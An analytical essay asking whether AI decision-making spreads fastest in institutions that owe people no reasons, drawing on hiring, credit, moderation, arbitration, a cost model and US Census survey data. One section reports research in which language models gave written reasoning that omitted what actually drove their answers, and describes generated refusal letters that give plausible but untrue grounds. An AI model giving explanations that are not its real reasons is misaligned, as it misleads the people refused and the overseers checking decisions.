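# AI adoption in institutions that do not explain their decisions

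## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Many institutions make decisions about people without telling them why. An employer passes over an applicant, a social network deletes a post, or a private arbitrator rules against one side of a business dispute, and the loser may get no reasons and have nobody to complain to. Some of these institutions now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or draft the decision. The claim is that AI spreads fastest in institutions that already left human decisions unexplained. If so, much of the decision-making by AI happens where people are least likely to catch its mistakes. But the claim may well be false, since lenders were among the earliest and heaviest users of automated scoring, and US law has required them to explain their refusals for about fifty years.

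In 2008 a man applied to the parcel carrier UPS for a part-time job handling packages and was rejected. He sued. According to an opinion of the Eighth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, UPS interviewers recorded a rejection by picking a single preset code, such as "poor interview responses" or "poor job history", even where several applied. UPS had no general duty to tell him which code it picked, because US employers need not give a reason for not hiring someone, according to the website of the law firm KGG Law. British applicants can ask for an explanation but cannot insist on one, according to *Being rejected or told not to apply*, guidance from Acas, the UK's workplace advisory service.

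Suppose a US bank turns the same man down for a loan. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a regulation of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the bank to send him specific reasons or tell him that he can ask for them. Saying that he fell short of the bank's internal standards or its qualifying score is not specific enough, but "length of residence" would be.

Either the hiring decision or the bank's decision could plausibly be easier to automate, so the question needs evidence. In hiring, software could pick one code from a list, and no one would have to justify the choice to the applicant. But the bank has already had to break its decision into factors it can name, and a list of factors is much of what a scoring formula needs.

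### Opacity and the safeguards against it

Institutional opacity is an institution's freedom to decide without disclosure, written reasons, appeal or outside review. Technical opacity is the difficulty of saying why a particular model produced a particular output. The phrase "black box" covers both, which causes a lot of confusion. A points table in a manager's locked drawer is institutionally opaque, but anyone who opened the drawer could follow it. A neural network at a bank that must explain every refusal is technically opaque, even though the bank is not free to withhold its reasons.

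*Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, repeats the researcher Jenna Burrell's finer division of opacity into deliberate concealment, a user's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. Concealment is a form of institutional opacity and the mismatch is a form of technical opacity, while the opacity caused by lack of training depends on who is looking. Burrell was classifying machine-learning systems, but institutions concealed their reasons long before they used such systems.

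Technical and institutional opacity interact. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that whoever chooses the algorithm also controls how technically opaque it is. They add that explainable models often perform nearly as well as inscrutable ones, and that an institution can usually disclose something useful even about an inscrutable model, such as its training data or objectives. An institution that owes nobody an explanation can therefore choose an inscrutable model with little downside and later blame the model for its own failure to explain decisions. Technical opacity would then be partly a product of institutional opacity, the kind the claim is about.

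Four safeguards limit it. One is disclosure, which means publishing the general rules, criteria and tools the institution uses to make decisions. Facebook had public Community Standards for years, but it did not publish the internal guidelines its moderators used until April 2018, when it released them with *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, a post by its head of global policy (Bickert, 2018).

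Written reasons are a statement that gives the affected person the actual grounds for the decision in their case. A general rulebook does not qualify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what online platforms in the European Union must provide, including the type of restriction, the grounds, and the facts and circumstances behind the decision.

An appeal is a request by the affected person to have the decision made again, inside or outside the institution. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer changes in the person's favour. It gives some idea of how often first decisions are wrong, but only among people who appealed. Outside review is examination by a court, regulator or independent body that can correct the decision or the system. It includes appeals to a court, but also audits that a regulator carries out without a request from an affected person.

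This matters mainly for adverse decisions, those that refuse, remove or reduce something a person asked for or had. People who are granted a loan, for example, rarely demand to know why. Missing safeguards can create an accountability gap, in which nobody has a duty to detect, explain or correct a wrong decision.

A safeguard can also exist in law and fail in practice. US state governments owe people due process, which generally includes a chance to contest a decision. Yet *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, of states that used algorithms and gave people no notice of a decision, an inadequate explanation, or too little information about how to appeal. Virginia Eubanks made an early version of the claim in The American Prospect (2014), where she argued that institutions design and test the most sweeping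 surveillance technologies in "low rights environments", where expectations of accountability are low. Her examples include American welfare programmes, whose recipients have rights on paper, and military operations, whose targets have few rights. Her evidence cannot establish the claim, because she was writing about where surveillance starts and offered cases, not rates of adoption.

### What counts as adoption

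For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people who worked in journalism, law, medicine or the public sector, or closely with people in those fields. They distinguish an organisation's choice to acquire and deploy an AI tool from an individual's choice to consult it regularly. For example, a hospital can buy software that its doctors then ignore.

The claim needs a narrower meaning than either. It should refer to decision adoption, the use of AI to make, draft or screen decisions about people. An employer that buys a chatbot to write job adverts has adopted AI, but not to make decisions about applicants. Yu and Talwalkar's term "reliance", the rate at which people replace their initial decision with the AI's output, comes closer. But it assumes that a person made an initial decision, which doesn't happen when software deletes a post within a second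 of its upload. Decision adoption also includes cases where a person approves a decision that AI has proposed or drafted, regardless of how meaningful that approval is.

"Fastest" is also hard to test, because it refers to speed and most available figures give the level of adoption at a single date. Credit could show high adoption but slow growth simply because it started early. Lenders began using AI decades ago if points-based scorecards count as AI, but much closer to when everyone else did if only machine learning counts.

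### What institutions owed people before AI

Marked against the four safeguards, the human processes looked roughly like this.

| Domain | Disclosure | Written reasons | Appeal | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration (US commercial) | Partial: rules public, awards mostly private | Partial: often only on request | Absent unless the parties agree to one | Partial: courts, on narrow grounds |
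| Courts (US civil) | Present | Partial: judges usually, juries rarely | Present | Present |
| Content moderation (Facebook before April 2018) | Partial: general standards only | Absent: no general duty | Absent for individual posts | Absent in practice |
| Credit (US consumers, since the 1970s) | Partial: scoring formulas private | Present | Absent: no duty to reconsider | Present: federal agencies |
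| Insurance (US) | Partial | Partial: notice in some cases | Partial: mainly health claims | Partial: varies by state |
| Hiring (US and UK private employers) | Absent | Absent, with narrow exceptions | Absent | Partial: discrimination suits |
| Visas (US consulates) | Partial: law public, officers' weighing private | Partial: often just the legal ground | Absent: the applicant can reapply | Absent, with rare exceptions |
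| National security (US watchlists) | Absent | Absent for most people | Partial: a request for redress | Partial: courts, with secret evidence |

The marks for courts, visas, watchlists and most of the insurance row are based on a rough reading of familiar US law, and a lawyer could dispute several of them. A "partial" mark can also make an institution look better than it is. Rejected job applicants may sue over discrimination, but Nolo's *Hiring Lawsuits and Legal Claims*, a legal guide for the public, explains that they seldom do, mainly because they rarely have the information to show, or even suspect, an illegal motive. Federal law does require notice of some adverse insurance and employment decisions (Consumer Compliance Outlook, *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*), but that duty is much narrower than the lender's.

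US creditors must explain adverse decisions to consumers, and credit scoring developed alongside that duty. US consumer credit therefore does not belong on lists of unexplained decisions, where credit often appears. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the Senate report on the 1976 credit law, which argued that creditors would be discouraged from discriminating only if they knew they had to explain their decisions.

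Arbitration only partly belongs on the list of institutions that do not explain their decisions. American arbitrators traditionally gave no reasons unless the parties asked, but Judicature, a journal published at Duke University, reports that most arbitration rules now require them. The law firm Mintz says the rules of the main arbitration bodies in London, Paris and Singapore call for reasons by default, and names the commercial rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) as an exception. *Award Preparation*, an undated and apparently older AAA guide, did not encourage arbitrators in domestic commercial cases to write opinions. Courts explain their decisions less than their reputation suggests, since a jury can decide a case without giving reasons.

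### Three tests

One test is to rank the domains by how few safeguards they had, rank them again by how far they have adopted AI for decisions, and see whether the two orders agree. Hiring and content moderation near the top for adoption, with courts and credit near the bottom, would support the claim, while credit near the top would count against it. This test is the easiest to run but also the weakest. With eight domains, a rank correlation has to reach roughly 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement, to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Institutions that disclose little in general also tend to disclose little about their AI, so the ranking will undercount adoption where it should be highest if the claim is true.

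A better test follows the same institutions before and after a duty changes. The EU's Digital Services Act is the obvious case. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) describes the Act as due process regulation for companies, with steps that include a statement of reasons, an internal appeal and an external appeal. The duty to give reasons applied first to the largest platforms and then, from February 2024, to all online platforms, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an audit of the platforms' filings. If the claim is right, automated moderation should have grown more slowly once the duty applied, and the largest platforms should have slowed relative to the small ones during the few months when the duty covered only them. Steady or faster growth would count against the claim.

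A before-and-after comparison is difficult because it lacks a baseline. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* recently showed 3.8 billion statements of reasons from a six-month period, with 43 per cent of decisions fully automated. A great deal of automation therefore coexists with a duty to explain, which is already awkward for a strong version of the claim. But the duty created this record, and there is no matching figure from earlier years. The platforms' own reports do not provide one, because their formats varied widely and the first harmonised reports appeared only in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

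The remaining test compares similar institutions that have different duties to explain their decisions. In the US, this comparison can be made within a single lender. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing, under the same CFPB regulation that protects consumers more fully. More automation in lending to these larger businesses would support the claim, but their loans are also fewer, bigger and less alike, which discourages automation regardless of the duty to explain. A content delivery network (a service that stores copies of websites close to their users) may scan for child-abuse material, and Husovec notes that, unlike a social network, it need not justify its decisions or hear appeals. Arbitration may give the fairest comparison, because commercial disputes with comparable stakes are decided under rules that differ on whether reasons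 are the default. Even there, the bodies that require reasons handle more international cases.

### What else could explain the pattern

Three other things could make AI spread quickly, and each is tangled up with institutional opacity.

Case volume is the most troublesome confounder. The Commission's count works out at about 21 million moderation decisions a day, or some 245 a second. No workforce could make all those decisions or write individual reasons for them at that rate. High volume can therefore lead institutions both to automate decisions and to leave them unexplained, so the two would occur together even if neither caused the other.

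Digital records matter because a model needs past cases to learn from. A lender has repayment histories in a standard format, while an arbitrator has a small set of documents specific to one dispute. Cost pressure also matters, since an institution that is short of money may cut both its explanations and its staff. Yu and Talwalkar reviewed ten earlier papers on why organisations adopt AI. All ten mentioned problems with data quality or availability, and four mentioned cost or time savings. Five named a lack of suitable data governance and regulation, apparently as an obstacle. That fits poorly with the idea that institutions rush to use AI where there are few rules, although these papers are about buying AI, not using it to decide cases.

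A before-and-after comparison controls for these confounders best, because a platform's volume, records and costs change little in the month when a new duty to explain begins. In a ranking of domains, which controls for them least well, the most informative comparison is probably between consumer credit and content moderation. Both have many cases and digital records, but they had very different duties to explain. If lenders automated as readily as platforms did, volume and data would account for most of what the claim is meant to explain.

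## Theories of why unexplained decisions might attract AI, and why they might not

Large caseloads and good digital records give an institution a reason to automate whether or not it explains its decisions. Some writers think organisations also automate because it helps them avoid answering for what they decide. Others expect AI to go first to decisions that are easy to write down as rules, and institutions often explain those decisions already.

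### Accountability sinks

In April 1999 a KLM flight from Beijing landed at Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, with 440 ground squirrels and no import papers for them. Staff could not forward the animals to the customer in Athens or send them back, so on the orders of the Dutch agriculture department they put them all through an industrial shredder. KLM later called the order unethical, but said its employees had acted "formally correctly" in obeying it.

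The economist Dan Davies tells this story in a book about bad decisions by large organisations, and Sustrik's *Accountability sinks*, an essay on the book, quotes it at length. An accountability sink is an arrangement that absorbs or hides the consequences of a decision, so that nobody has to answer for it. According to Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the same book, Davies thinks a sink "has to break a link" so that the affected person's reaction never reaches the system that made the decision. His "fundamental law of accountability" is that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. An airline gate attendant who tells you that you have lost your seat cannot give it back, and company policy keeps you away from anyone who could.

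Software suits institutions that do not explain their decisions because someone sets a rule or trains a model once, the software applies it to everybody, and the employee who takes complaints has no power over it. A Working Library treats this as a bigger version of a service that organisations already had, and infers that people who have failed to hold a corporation to account will probably do no better against its algorithm.

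An institution that already ignores complaints may have little need for a machine to blame. Blaming a machine is most useful to people who would otherwise have to answer for something. UnHerd, a British online magazine, bluntly predicted that confusing machines will destroy accountability, "which is one reason powerful people will like them". Its example is Jeremy Hunt, who as UK health secretary told the House of Commons that "a computer algorithm failure" had caused 450,000 patients in England to miss breast cancer screenings. Parliament could question Hunt. If blaming the computer is the attraction, AI should appeal most to institutions that do face questions, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that unexplained decisions attract AI.

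Fear of blame inside the organisation could still give these institutions some reason to use AI. A comment on *Accountability sinks* quotes the writer Ivan Vendrov, who thinks companies rely on crude metrics because nobody wants to be responsible for a judgment, or to trust a colleague with one. A recruiter who owes rejected applicants no explanation may still worry about what her manager will say after a bad hire, and a machine's score gives her some protection. This seems plausible, but it applies equally to a loan officer who worries about defaults, so it gives no reason for AI to spread faster in opaque institutions than in banks.

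A better argument, drawn from another of Sustrik's examples, is that a duty to give reasons can deter institutions from adopting rules they would be embarrassed to explain. A credit company issued cards with room for a name of only 24 characters. When employees pointed out that some applicants had longer names, the business team decided to reject those applicants, because there were few of them and redesigning the card was more trouble. The company did not tell the applicants why. A US lender would have had to send each of them the specific reason, and would have found it awkward to write that their name was too long. An institution without this duty can use any rule that saves it money, including one that a model has found in old data and that nobody would want to defend.

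Formal rules can support accountability. Another commenter on the essay would rather face the worst American judge than the best North Korean one, because the American judge has to follow rules and the loser can appeal. Accountability also does not always require punishment. After a runway collision in Los Angeles killed 35 people in 1991, the controller responsible told her supervisor what she believed had happened. Nobody punished her, and investigators could look beyond her mistake to how the airport handled traffic. Sustrik offers this as a case where limiting accountability was useful, but it is hard to call it a sink in Davies's sense, because information about the mistake reached the people who could change the system.

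### Deciders who serve themselves

Davies thinks this can happen without anyone intending it. In a New Books Network interview, *The Unaccountability Machine*, he says that "the system is not conscious and so does not have incentives", although it responds to stimuli in consistent ways. Cofone and Strandburg, by contrast, start from incentives. They describe a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts for a principal but knows more and wants something different. They treat the public as the principal, even when the agent is a private employer or lender, because anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give such firms duties to the public. That seems reasonable for a bank, but less so for an arbitrator whom two companies have hired to settle a private dispute.

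The agent can fail the public when it designs the system. Every decision process needs a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whatever the decision should depend on, such as a maths test for a job that requires maths. A cheap proxy saves the agent money, while most of the harm falls on the people it wrongly rejects. The agent then has reasons to hide the design, because disclosure can bring lawsuits, embarrassment and competition, and mostly benefits other people.

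Automation doesn't remove this problem because, as Cofone and Strandburg put it, discretion moves upstream to whoever designs or buys the system. Amazon once trained a CV-screening program on its own hiring records, which favoured men. Bias that had come from individual managers' choices then came from one decision about what data to use, which no applicant could see.

Deciders defend secrecy by saying that applicants would game a published system or that competitors would copy it. They rarely say that they want secrecy for their own benefit. Cofone and Strandburg think deciders exaggerate both risks. Gaming is a serious threat only if the proxy is loosely related to what the decider wants to know, people can change the feature it measures, the change takes little effort or money, and it does not make them more deserving. People cannot change their age, for example, and an applicant who takes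 a course in software that a job requires becomes a better applicant. Security agencies also cite gaming, with much more at stake. A government that commissions a bespoke system has already paid the developer to invent it, so the developer does not need protection from copying as a further reward.

One proposal would first require anyone using an important decision system to publish its error profile, meaning how often it wrongly refuses people (false negatives) and how often it wrongly favours them (false positives), across the whole population and for each significant group. These figures don't reveal the system's code or weights, so they are of little use to competitors or people trying to cheat the system.

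The figures then determine how much more the decider has to reveal:

- If the system makes few errors of either type for any group, there is little reason to suspect self-dealing.
- If it makes many errors of both types, the decider must justify using it, and will usually have to disclose a great deal about it.
- If its accuracy is middling, much depends on whether the errors lean heavily one way or fall more on some groups than others. Either pattern should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of more disclosure, meaning that the decider must disclose more unless it can explain the pattern.

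An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system with a 10 per cent error rate that is right 97 per cent of the time for one group and 65 per cent for another. Those figures are consistent if the first group makes up about 78 per cent of cases. Further disclosure would come in stages, perhaps beginning with the system's objectives and data sources. Where publication would do serious harm, the details could go to an auditor, an agency or a court instead.

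An employer with more good applicants than jobs loses almost nothing when its software wrongly rejects some of them, but it wastes an interview on each weak applicant who gets through. Its software will therefore tend to err towards rejection. Cofone and Strandburg accept some of this as a sensible way to save on screening, but they object when one group bears most of the wrongful rejections, as they suspect women did at Amazon.

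Wrongful refusals are hard to measure because employers never learn how rejected applicants would have done the job, and lenders never learn whether refused borrowers would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more intensively. They also count a missing error profile as a warning sign. As a fallback, they would compare outcomes between groups, which does not require knowing the right answers but gives weaker evidence, since groups can differ for legitimate reasons. Appeals would supply some of the missing information, so the test is hardest to apply where it would be most useful, in institutions that hear no appeals.

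This theory gives a good reason to expect worse and more secretive AI systems where nobody can demand an explanation, but less reason to expect faster adoption. An employer who wants to put little effort into choosing fairly can already do so without AI, by giving a tired recruiter a pile of CVs, though AI makes this cheaper.

### Decisions that already look like rules

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the American legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman give a reason to expect a different pattern. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from codified justice, which puts standardisation first. A judge who weighs a defendant's whole life before passing sentence is practising equitable justice. Codified justice is older than AI. Their examples, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship,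 include the US federal sentencing guidelines and the grids that officials use to award disability benefits.

They expect AI to "foster and benefit from" a turn towards codified justice. Standardised decisions are easier to automate, and standardising saves more money once automation is available, so the process can reinforce itself. It may also be hard to reverse. Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warns that translating rules into algorithms makes them more permanent, which makes it harder for the law to develop.

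Jotwell discusses a small example from football. Video review generally settles whether a goal has been scored, which is the question closest to a plain matter of fact. For a possible penalty or sending-off, it is only advice, and the referee makes the final decision.

If Re and Solow-Niederman are right, AI should spread fastest where decisions already follow rules. Rule-like decisions are also the easiest to explain, so this looks like bad news for the claim. But an institution can follow detailed rules and keep them to itself, as Facebook did until 2018. Rules and explanations can come apart in both directions:

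| | Mostly rule-like | Mostly discretionary |
|---|---|---|
| **Must give reasons** | US consumer credit | Most judges' rulings |
| **Need not give reasons** | Facebook moderation before April 2018 | Jury verdicts; the final choice between job candidates |

The claim implies that AI spreads faster in the bottom row than in the top row, while Re and Solow-Niederman's argument implies that it spreads faster in the left column than in the right. The Facebook case doesn't help us choose between them, because both lead us to expect plenty of AI there. Credit decisions and the final choice between job candidates are much more useful. If lenders automated their refusals long before employers let software choose between finalists, then having rules mattered more to adoption than being free not to explain decisions.

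Re and Solow-Niederman's argument may describe the AI of 2019, when they wrote it, better than the AI of today. Language models could not yet draft a passable judgment in a messy dispute, and Crootof thought that same year that AI was particularly unsuited to the balancing of values that judges often have to do. Software can now produce something that at least reads like discretionary judgment, so the right-hand column is more open to automation, and the freedom not to explain may matter more there than it did.

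### Volume, records and outputs that are cheap to check

Other writers give more ordinary reasons for adoption. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, says that public bodies took up algorithms because they seemed to offer efficient, low-cost or "neutral" ways to use large amounts of data. Crootof mentions automated traffic citations and customer complaints. Although drivers can usually contest a citation in court and companies can often ignore a complaint, both kinds of case are numerous and individually small.

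How easily an institution can check AI's output also matters. A moderator can look at a deleted photograph and decide within seconds whether the software was right. A lender must wait longer, but eventually learns which borrowers repaid. Checking a draft arbitration award properly means reading the file, which is most of the work the draft was supposed to save. On this view, AI should do well in moderation and credit and badly in arbitration, whether or not institutions have to explain their decisions.

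An institution that doesn't care about quality can buy a decision system without checking how well it works. Cofone and Strandburg compare such systems to what economists call credence goods, which buyers struggle to evaluate even after using them. If nobody can tell whether an award was right, and the loser cannot complain, a mediocre system may still sell well. Hard-to-check decisions could therefore put off careful institutions and attract careless ones. This is one of the more worrying ways in which unexplained decisions might attract AI, and a survey of how many institutions use AI would not reveal it.

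### Whether machines are easier to inspect than people

The arguments that unexplained decisions attract AI all assume that automation makes decisions harder to question. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that it can make them easier to question. A manager who is asked why she rejected a candidate may lie or may not know. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the training data and the outcome that its designers chose for it to predict. The investigator can also change one detail of an application and run it again to see whether the result changes. This test would not work on a manager, because she would remember the first application.

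Amazon's CV program is evidence for this view, although Cofone and Strandburg use it to make a different point. The company found the program's bias by testing it. The managers whose choices had supplied the training data had been biased for years, but no comparable test was available for them. Human decisions are also not a high standard to compare AI against. Elie Mystal's essay on AI judges, *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?* (2026), calls the outcomes of the existing American legal system "fickle, unfair, and prejudiced".

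Kleinberg and his co-authors are optimistic only if someone keeps the records and the law lets investigators see them. An institution that is free to decide in secret can prevent outsiders from inspecting its system, as Amazon could have done. So the ability to inspect a system helps most where outside review already exists, and an institution's secrecy can cancel that advantage completely.

A related dispute is about how much explanation to demand from algorithms. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard. People are poor at knowing why they decided something, they argue, and we normally accept explanations in terms of beliefs and goals without asking what happened in the person's neurons. They would ask algorithms for the same kind of explanation, and they think some proposed rules demand more than is necessary or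 helpful. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, defend the double standard and describe situations in which algorithms should have to be more transparent than people. Scale seems to support their view, because a flaw in a widely used model affects everyone assessed with it, while a prejudiced official has only one caseload.

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks both sides have chosen the wrong comparison. We rely on doctors and engineers whose reasoning we could not follow without years of training, and we are usually right to. In her view, transparency is mainly a proxy for trustworthiness, so an opaque system may be acceptable if its trustworthiness can be established another way. This is persuasive for weather forecasts, where anyone can count the errors, but much less so for an institution that never learns which of its refusals were mistakes,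 because then neither the machine nor the expert has a track record to trust.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson object to AI judges for reasons unrelated to transparency. According to a review in Jotwell, they would want a human to judge even if all the practical arguments for human judgment failed. Even a perfect explanation of an AI judge's decision would therefore not satisfy people who share their view.

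The double-standard dispute has a direct bearing on the claim. If the law demands more explanation from a machine than from a person, AI becomes relatively expensive wherever that law applies and stays cheap everywhere else. That alone could make AI spread fastest in institutions with no duties. Under an equal standard the effect might be small, or even run the other way. (What people in fact demand of machines is a question for experiments.)

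### A simple cost model

Some arithmetic shows when a duty to explain would slow AI down. Suppose an institution is comparing a human process, H, with an AI process, A. For each process:

- c is the cost of making one decision.
- r is the cost of giving reasons for one adverse decision.
- a is the share of adverse decisions that people appeal.
- x is the cost of handling one appeal.

Let d be the share of all decisions that are adverse, and assume it is the same for both processes. The institution's gain per decision from switching to AI is then

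gain = (cH − cA) + d[(rH − rA) + (aH·xH − aA·xA)]

The first bracket is the saving on the decision itself. The rest is the difference in the cost of explaining adverse decisions and hearing appeals against them, which is zero if the institution has no duty to do either.

In an invented example, a human decision costs 6 and an AI decision costs 0.5. One decision in ten is adverse. Having a person write reasons costs 10. People appeal 5 per cent of adverse human decisions and 10 per cent of adverse AI decisions, and each appeal costs 400.

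With no duties, the gain is 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 per decision, and the institution switches.

Now suppose the institution must give reasons and hear appeals, and its model is so opaque that reconstructing the reasons for one refusal costs 60, which is 50 more than with human staff. Appeals cost 40 per refusal instead of 20. Together these add 70 per refusal, or an average of 7 per decision. The gain from using AI falls to −1.5 per decision, so the institution keeps its human staff.

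Finally, suppose a language model can write the reasons at a cost of 1 per refusal. The institution then saves 9 per refusal on reasons but still loses 20 on appeals, so the duties cost it a net 11 per refusal, or 1.1 per decision. The gain from switching is 4.4, so the institution switches after all.

Separating the two duties gives a fuller picture:

| Duties | Gain if reasons cost AI 60 | Gain if reasons cost AI 1 |
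|---|---:|---:|
| None | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Reasons only | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| Appeals only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Reasons and appeals | −1.5 | 4.4 |

If the model is opaque, neither duty alone is enough to stop the switch to AI, but both together are. If AI can produce reasons cheaply, a duty to give reasons makes it more attractive than no duty would, because it can also write the letters at lower cost.

Duties to give reasons and hear appeals slow AI adoption only if they cost more with AI than with the human process (rA + aA·xA > rH + aH·xH). In the example, reasons and appeals cost 30 per adverse decision for the human process, 100 for the opaque model and 41 for the model with cheap reasons. If well-written letters dissuaded enough people from appealing to cut the appeal rate for AI refusals from 10 to 7.25 per cent, the cost for the model with cheap reasons would fall to 30, the same as for the human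 process, and the duties would make no difference to adoption. With both duties in force, AI stops paying for itself once its reasons cost more than 45 each.

The number of decisions matters because the system costs money to set up. If setup costs 1 million, an institution with no duties needs about 182,000 decisions to recover it, and one with both duties and cheap reasons needs about 227,000. The difference would hardly matter to a social network. An arbitration body that hears a few hundred disputes a year would never reach either number, even if it were free to withhold its reasons.

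The formula also leaves out the loss to someone who is wrongly refused, which is what worries Cofone and Strandburg. If an appeal costs the institution 400, the cheapest improvement may be to discourage the appeal. The wrongly refused person's loss would affect the calculation only if the institution faced something like a fine or a court award.

### Generated reasons that are not the real grounds

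The figure of 1 for a language model's reasons is the price of a letter, whether or not the letter is true. If a scoring model refuses an applicant and a language model writes the explanation, the language model may have only the application and the result. It can write a sensible account of why a lender might refuse such a person without access to this lender's reasons. Such a letter would not give the actual grounds, even if every sentence about the applicant were accurate.

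Using one model for both jobs does not solve this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to answer "(A)" when it was wrong. Their written reasoning gave other grounds for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern. An applicant who received reasoning like that would not learn what had gone wrong, and might base an appeal on something that had played no part in the decision.

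People also give incomplete or inaccurate explanations. The UPS interviewers who recorded a single code when several applied did not give a full account, and Zerilli and his co-authors would add that people often misreport their own reasons in good faith. But a person needs some effort to write a bad explanation, and it may contradict the file or the explanation in the next letter. With a language model, an institution can give every refused applicant a fluent, individual and consistent explanation with almost no effort.

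Busuioc argues that public bodies should prefer interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly, so that officials can explain decisions to citizens. This addresses the problem at its source but rules out some models. She also points out that when an algorithm informs an official's decision, people need to examine both how the algorithm reached its output and what part that output played in the decision. A generated letter can be wrong about both, giving invented grounds for the model's output and implying that an official weighed the case when she only clicked "approve".

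Human sign-off, a person's approval of a decision proposed or drafted by an AI system, is a weak safeguard against false reasons. *The decision no one authored*, an essay on responsibility for automated decisions, argues that the usual demand for human control can provide a person to whom others can trace the outcome, even if that person never exercised the judgment behind it. A convincing letter may make an official even less inclined to look further.

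A fairly easy test can check a refusal letter for missing reasons, using the advantage that Kleinberg and his co-authors describe. For example, a letter might say that the bank refused a loan because the applicant had not lived at her address for long enough and had too much debt. The tester corrects both in the application, changes nothing else and runs it through the scoring model again. If the result is still a refusal, the letter left something out. Changing only one would prove less, since either might have been enough for a refusal. The bank could run this test on every letter before sending it, and a regulator could run it on a sample. The applicant can't, because she doesn't have the model.

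## Surveys of AI use across industries

If institutions that do not have to explain their decisions adopt AI sooner, their industries should have higher rates of AI use. The best American figures by industry come from the US Census Bureau, which has asked firms about AI since 2023. In the survey round that ended on 3 May 2026, 39.7 per cent of firms in the information sector had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The sector includes online platforms as well as broadcasters, telecoms companies and software publishers. The rate was 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, about 14 per cent in retail and 19.8 per cent nationally.

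Platforms have historically explained very little about their decisions and lenders quite a lot, so this order mildly favours the claim, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### How the Census Bureau counts AI users

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million non-farm businesses that have employees and at least $1,000 in receipts. The sample is split into six panels. The Bureau contacts one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the questions every 12 weeks for a year. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Bureau added a longer set of questions about AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a Census working paper and poster, reports that about 117,000 firms responded in that period, a response rate of around 10 per cent.

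The wording of the main question strongly affects how much AI use firms report. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that reported use rose by 47 per cent in professional services and 159 per cent in manufacturing when the wording changed. Presumably many manufacturers used AI in the office but not on the production line.

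The Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The new name seems to have made little difference. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied, 2026), a consultant's compilation of the Census data, gives the national rate as 24.6 per cent in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2 and 25.0 per cent in the next two.

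Other surveys give very different levels of AI use. Allen compares the Census figure for late 2025, about 18 per cent of firms, with two other surveys. In one, 41 per cent of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. In the other, executives' answers implied that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms using AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a measure based on payments, which shows that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, about twice the Census rate at the time.

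The order of industries is more stable than the level. Allen gives figures for these six from both the Census survey and the worker survey:

| Sector | Firms using AI, late 2025 | Workers using generative AI, November 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and leasing | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
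| Hotels and restaurants | 8% | 21% |

Only professional services and finance swap places, and they are one point apart in the second column. So it is reasonable to treat the ranking as real, though no single percentage deserves much weight.

### Running the ranking test

Four of the eight domains compared earlier can't be used in this test. The Bureau surveys businesses, which excludes courts, visas and national security because they are government work. (Federal agencies list their AI systems in a separate inventory.) Hiring happens in every industry, and almost all private US employers are free not to explain a rejection, so hiring can't account for differences between industries. The other four domains fall into three sectors, with content moderation in information, arbitration in professional services, and credit and insurance in finance.

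The firm figures for these three sectors fall in the order the claim predicts, with platforms highest, arbitrators next and lenders lowest. But three sectors can be ordered in only six ways, so a match would occur by chance one time in six. The worker survey does not match the predicted order, because finance ranks slightly ahead of professional services. Among very large firms, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives rates of 50 to 60 per cent for all three sectors, which leaves little basis for ranking them.

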